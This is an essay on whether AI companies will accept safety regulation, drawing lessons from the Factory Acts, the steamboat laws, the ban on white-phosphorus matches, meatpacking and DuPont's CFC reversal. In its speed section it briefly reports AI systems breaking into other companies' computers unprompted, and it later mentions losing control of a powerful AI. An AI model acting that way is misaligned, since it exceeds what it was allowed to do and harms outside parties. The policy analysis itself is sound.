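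The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputes the popular belief that ordinary British workers waited half a century to benefit from the Industrial Revolution. Its paper *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* cites research that labour's share of income hardly changed between 1820 and 1870, and adds that productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year until 1830, so there was little to share. These are fair points about the average worker, but the weavers still fared badly. ITIF also argues that competition forced owners to pass their savings on to customers. If so, a mill owner could not easily shorten the working day unless his competitors did too, which fits Thackrah's story of the shrinking dinner hour.

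Jason Crawford's *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, published by The Roots of Progress, describes a way of making factories safer that hardly depended on inspectors. In the 1910s most American states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay a fixed sum for almost any injury at work, whoever was at fault. A fatal accident had cost a company hundreds of dollars, and now it cost a few thousand. Companies hired safety engineers, who put guards on machines and redesigned the controls. In steel, injuries per million hours worked fell from 80.8 in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939. Shorter hours and lower staff turnover explain some of the fall, and a few large firms had started safety programmes before the new laws. But inspection can't explain much of the fall, because American states typically had fewer than one inspector per thousand workshops.

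### When a similarity counts as evidence

An analogy supports a prediction only when the two cases share the features that produced the result in the first. Cotton mills and AI data centres both use a lot of power, for example, but this similarity doesn't help predict whether AI companies will accept regulation, since nobody attributes mill owners' acceptance of the Factory Acts to the cost of coal.

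By the 1860s most cotton employers tolerated limits that many of them had fought. It probably helped that the limits bound every British competitor, that inspectors could check compliance, that the limits cost less than owners had feared, and that organised workers kept pressing the issue. A difference between mills and AI companies matters to the comparison if it strengthens or weakens one of these causes.

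### Numbers, measurement and cost

Leonard Horner had hundreds of mills to inspect, while only a few companies build frontier models. Each company knows its rivals and can study what they release. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a proposal for regulation in July 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive all praised it within days, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A few companies are more likely to accept a common rule than several hundred mill owners were, but they can also agree more easily on which rules to resist. A regulator may also struggle, as the steamboat judges did, to find experts with no stake in the industry.

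The ten-hour limit on the working day did not go out of date as machines improved, but a threshold for AI can do so quickly. SB 1047 applied only to models that passed both a computing threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost threshold of $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, it would drop below $100 million after about 16 months, and a developer could then train a model just over the computing threshold without the bill applying. The bill let officials change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the cost threshold.

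Companies are less likely to accept a strict limit when compliance is hard to measure, because they can't tell whether their rivals are obeying it. They may still accept a loose limit, because they expect to stay under it anyway.

Disclosure costs a large AI company very little, so it can accept a disclosure law more easily than a mill owner could accept a shorter day. But AI companies are less likely to accept a limit on how capable their models may become, or how fast they may improve, than mill owners were to accept a ten-hour day. A mill on shorter hours could still sell the same cloth, and many owners already had less need of young children's labour than their fathers had. AI companies compete mainly on how capable their models are, so a limit on capability would restrict what they sell.

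### Who sees the harm and who complains

Neighbours could see a mill's lighted windows and the children walking home. Steamboat accidents were more visible still. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned near New York while racing another boat, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed its second Steamboat Act 33 days after the wreck. (It regulated boilers in detail and forgot to ban racing.)

Much of the riskiest work at an AI company happens on its own computers, and outsiders may learn of a failure only if the company reports it. As a result, fewer people demand strict rules, and companies are less likely to accept them until something goes badly wrong in public. A serious accident could change that within a month, but a law written that quickly might have gaps like the one that left steamboats free to race.

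The mill workers had committees across Yorkshire and Lancashire and a grievance they felt every day. An AI catastrophe could harm almost anyone, so no group has a special reason to organise against it. Many people at risk are also satisfied customers of the AI companies. Even workers in obvious danger have seldom campaigned about rare accidents. Crawford reports that in the American building and coal trades, only eleven of more than 50,000 strikes in the last two decades of the nineteenth century were directly about safety.

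Voters may partly make up for this. Acemoglu and Johnson note that fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, whereas most adults can vote in the countries where the leading Western AI companies are based. People who lose work to AI may also organise, as the handloom weavers did. But they would probably ask for jobs or wages, and a company could satisfy them without testing its models. On balance, pressure from those at risk is weaker than it was in the mill towns, so companies are less likely to accept safety rules.

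### Speed and second chances

Parliament took 31 years after the first Factory Act to introduce inspectors, and three years after the Ten Hours Act to stop relays. Over the last three years, AI systems have gone from mostly answering questions to breaking into other companies' computers without being told to. An AI company can therefore object, with some justification, that a detailed rule will soon be obsolete.

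Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 is the standard example. Parliament wrote it for steam traction engines weighing up to fourteen tons. It limited them to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a man with a red flag to walk ahead. By the 1890s the speed limits also applied to motor cars of about a ton, and Parliament did not raise the national limit to fourteen miles an hour until 1896.

The speed of change also makes companies less likely to accept even well-drafted rules. Employers who changed their minds about the Factory Acts had usually lived with them for several years and found that they could still make money. AI companies may not work under the same rule long enough to get used to it.

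Parliament was also able to try again when its laws failed. The Acts of 1802 and 1819 mostly did, and thousands of children suffered for it. If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, they might not get another chance. An AI executive who believes the warnings about extinction expects to die along with everyone else, which is a reason to accept limits. Mill owners had no such reason, because their own children did not work at the machines. The risk of a permanent failure also makes it unwise to rely on slow amendment after failure, which is how the Factory Acts came to work.

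Crawford's mechanism has the same weakness, because nobody would survive an extinction to collect damages. But liability could work well for smaller harms. If an AI company had to pay a fixed sum whenever one of its agents broke into somebody's systems, nobody would need to prove which precaution the company had neglected, and the company would have a reason to find out for itself.

### How British match makers came to accept a ban

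Opponents of the ten-hour day warned that a British law could not restrain a mill in Saxony. The match trade solved a similar problem with foreign competitors.

White phosphorus made a match that would light on any rough surface, but its fumes destroyed the jawbones of some of the people who worked with it, a disease known as necrosis or "phossy jaw". In 1898 two French government chemists, Sevène and Cahen, found a safe substitute. The London firm Bryant & May soon bought the English patent, according to *The Match*. The firm had once used half the phosphorus that Britain imported. After it stopped using white phosphorus, an MP complained that it had dismissed its dentist and planned to take no further action under the special rules for match factories (Hansard).

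*The League and Labour* describes how an unofficial group, the International Association for Labour Legislation, got governments to negotiate a ban on white phosphorus in matches. Under a 1905 plan, the ban would have depended on every government's agreement, including Japan's (Hansard, 1905). Seven governments, including Germany, France and Italy, signed a convention without Japan at Berne in September 1906. Britain had told its delegates not to sign.

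The government hoped at first to manage with stricter factory rules, but found that they would cost the trade a lot. A ban on white phosphorus, however, would favour the two or three firms that held patents on safe matches, and it would do nothing about imports. Of the 10 million gross of boxes that Britain imported in 1907, about 4 million gross (576 million boxes) were not safety matches, and most of those probably contained white phosphorus. Norway and Sweden had forbidden the sale of such matches at home but still let their factories make them for export.

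By December 1908 all the British manufacturers had told the Home Office that they would accept a ban on white phosphorus matches if Parliament also banned importing them (Hansard, 1908). The patent holders agreed to let their competitors use the new processes for a nominal fee. The *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act, 1908* let inspectors take samples from any match factory for analysis. It became law on 21 December, and Britain joined the Berne Convention a week later.

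Lord Ronaldshay suspected that the manufacturers would form a trust and raise prices once the foreign matches were gone. His suspicion was reasonable, since the seven main firms had formed an association in 1905. But one firm shared its patents with its British rivals, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to hurt them. The manufacturers also gave up very little. Only ten firms still used white phosphorus, and the ban freed them from rules that the Home Secretary called elaborate and costly.

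### Why an AI treaty would be harder

The import ban on white phosphorus matches worked because a chemist could find the phosphorus in the match itself. A customs officer could not tell from a piece of cloth how long the spinner had worked. Cotton masters also sold most of their output abroad, where a British import ban would not have helped them. *International Reactions Due to Commerce* records that both masters and workers who faced competition from Bengal wanted the ten-hour law extended to India. Britain could have imposed the law there because it ruled India, but the United States has no such power over China.

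Governments can treat AI models on sale much as Britain treated matches. The European Union can keep an unsafe model off its market wherever the developer is based, so a European company need not fear that a foreign competitor will sell an untested model there. That makes companies more likely to accept rules about what they sell. Blocking sales does not help with a model that a company abroad uses only internally, or one that anybody can download. Testing a finished model also reveals less about how carefully its developer trained it than a chemical test reveals about a match.

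The countries at Berne could also tolerate others joining late. White phosphorus mainly hurt the workers who made the matches, so a country that stayed outside the convention harmed mostly its own people. Only ten countries had ratified it when the First World War began. China, India and Japan joined after 1919, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924). A dangerous AI system in one country could do harm in every country, which gives governments a stronger reason to want an agreement but also makes any country's absence from it more serious.

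Rivalry between states makes AI companies less likely to accept limits on development and gives them a respectable reason to refuse. Match manufacturers did not have this reason, because no government thought that matches would decide a war. Axios reports that the Trump administration resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" because it did not want to slow American companies in the race with China, although officials privately admitted that they could not leave AI entirely alone.

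### Industries with other endings

People cite the Factory Acts partly because they worked. If ten industries asked for a law and only one accepted a strict version, that industry would become the precedent, and anyone who knew only its history would think acceptance was normal. Nobody has a complete list of industries that asked for rules, so we can't calculate how often the requests were sincere. A few other cases at least show how much the results vary.

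America's big meatpackers opposed federal inspection until 1906, when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in their plants and customers lost confidence in the meat. The packers then backed a law, provided that taxpayers paid for the inspectors. Lindsey thinks that the industry's support weakened the law, and that the law burdened small firms more than large ones. He relies partly on historians who see many reforms of that period as favours to big business. But the packers ended up with government inspectors permanently in their plants, which was more than they had originally wanted.

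The Red Flag Act also had industry support, but from businesses it did not restrict. Lindsey reports that railways and horse-drawn carriage operators lobbied for it because they feared competition from steam vehicles. His source is a 2015 newspaper article, so the claim needs better evidence. If it is true, it shows why it matters whether a company asking for strict rules would have to obey them.

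The case of white lead, a poisonous ingredient of paint, contrasts with that of matches. An international convention of 1921 restricted its use inside buildings, but Britain never ratified the convention and chose milder precautions in 1926. In 1925 an MP asked, without offering proof, whether the Federation of British Industries had persuaded the War Office to drop its own rule against white lead (Hansard, 1925).

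DuPont, the American chemical company, opposed regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for years before supporting it. It was the largest producer of these gases, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they were dangerous, but it also helped to organise the industry's campaign against regulation. In 1986, a year after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, DuPont supported an international limit. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and like Britain's match law it restricted imports from countries that stayed outside. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts, but later that month the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

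DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from frontier models, so a limit on those models would threaten them far more. Google, which still makes most of its money from advertising, is more like DuPont.
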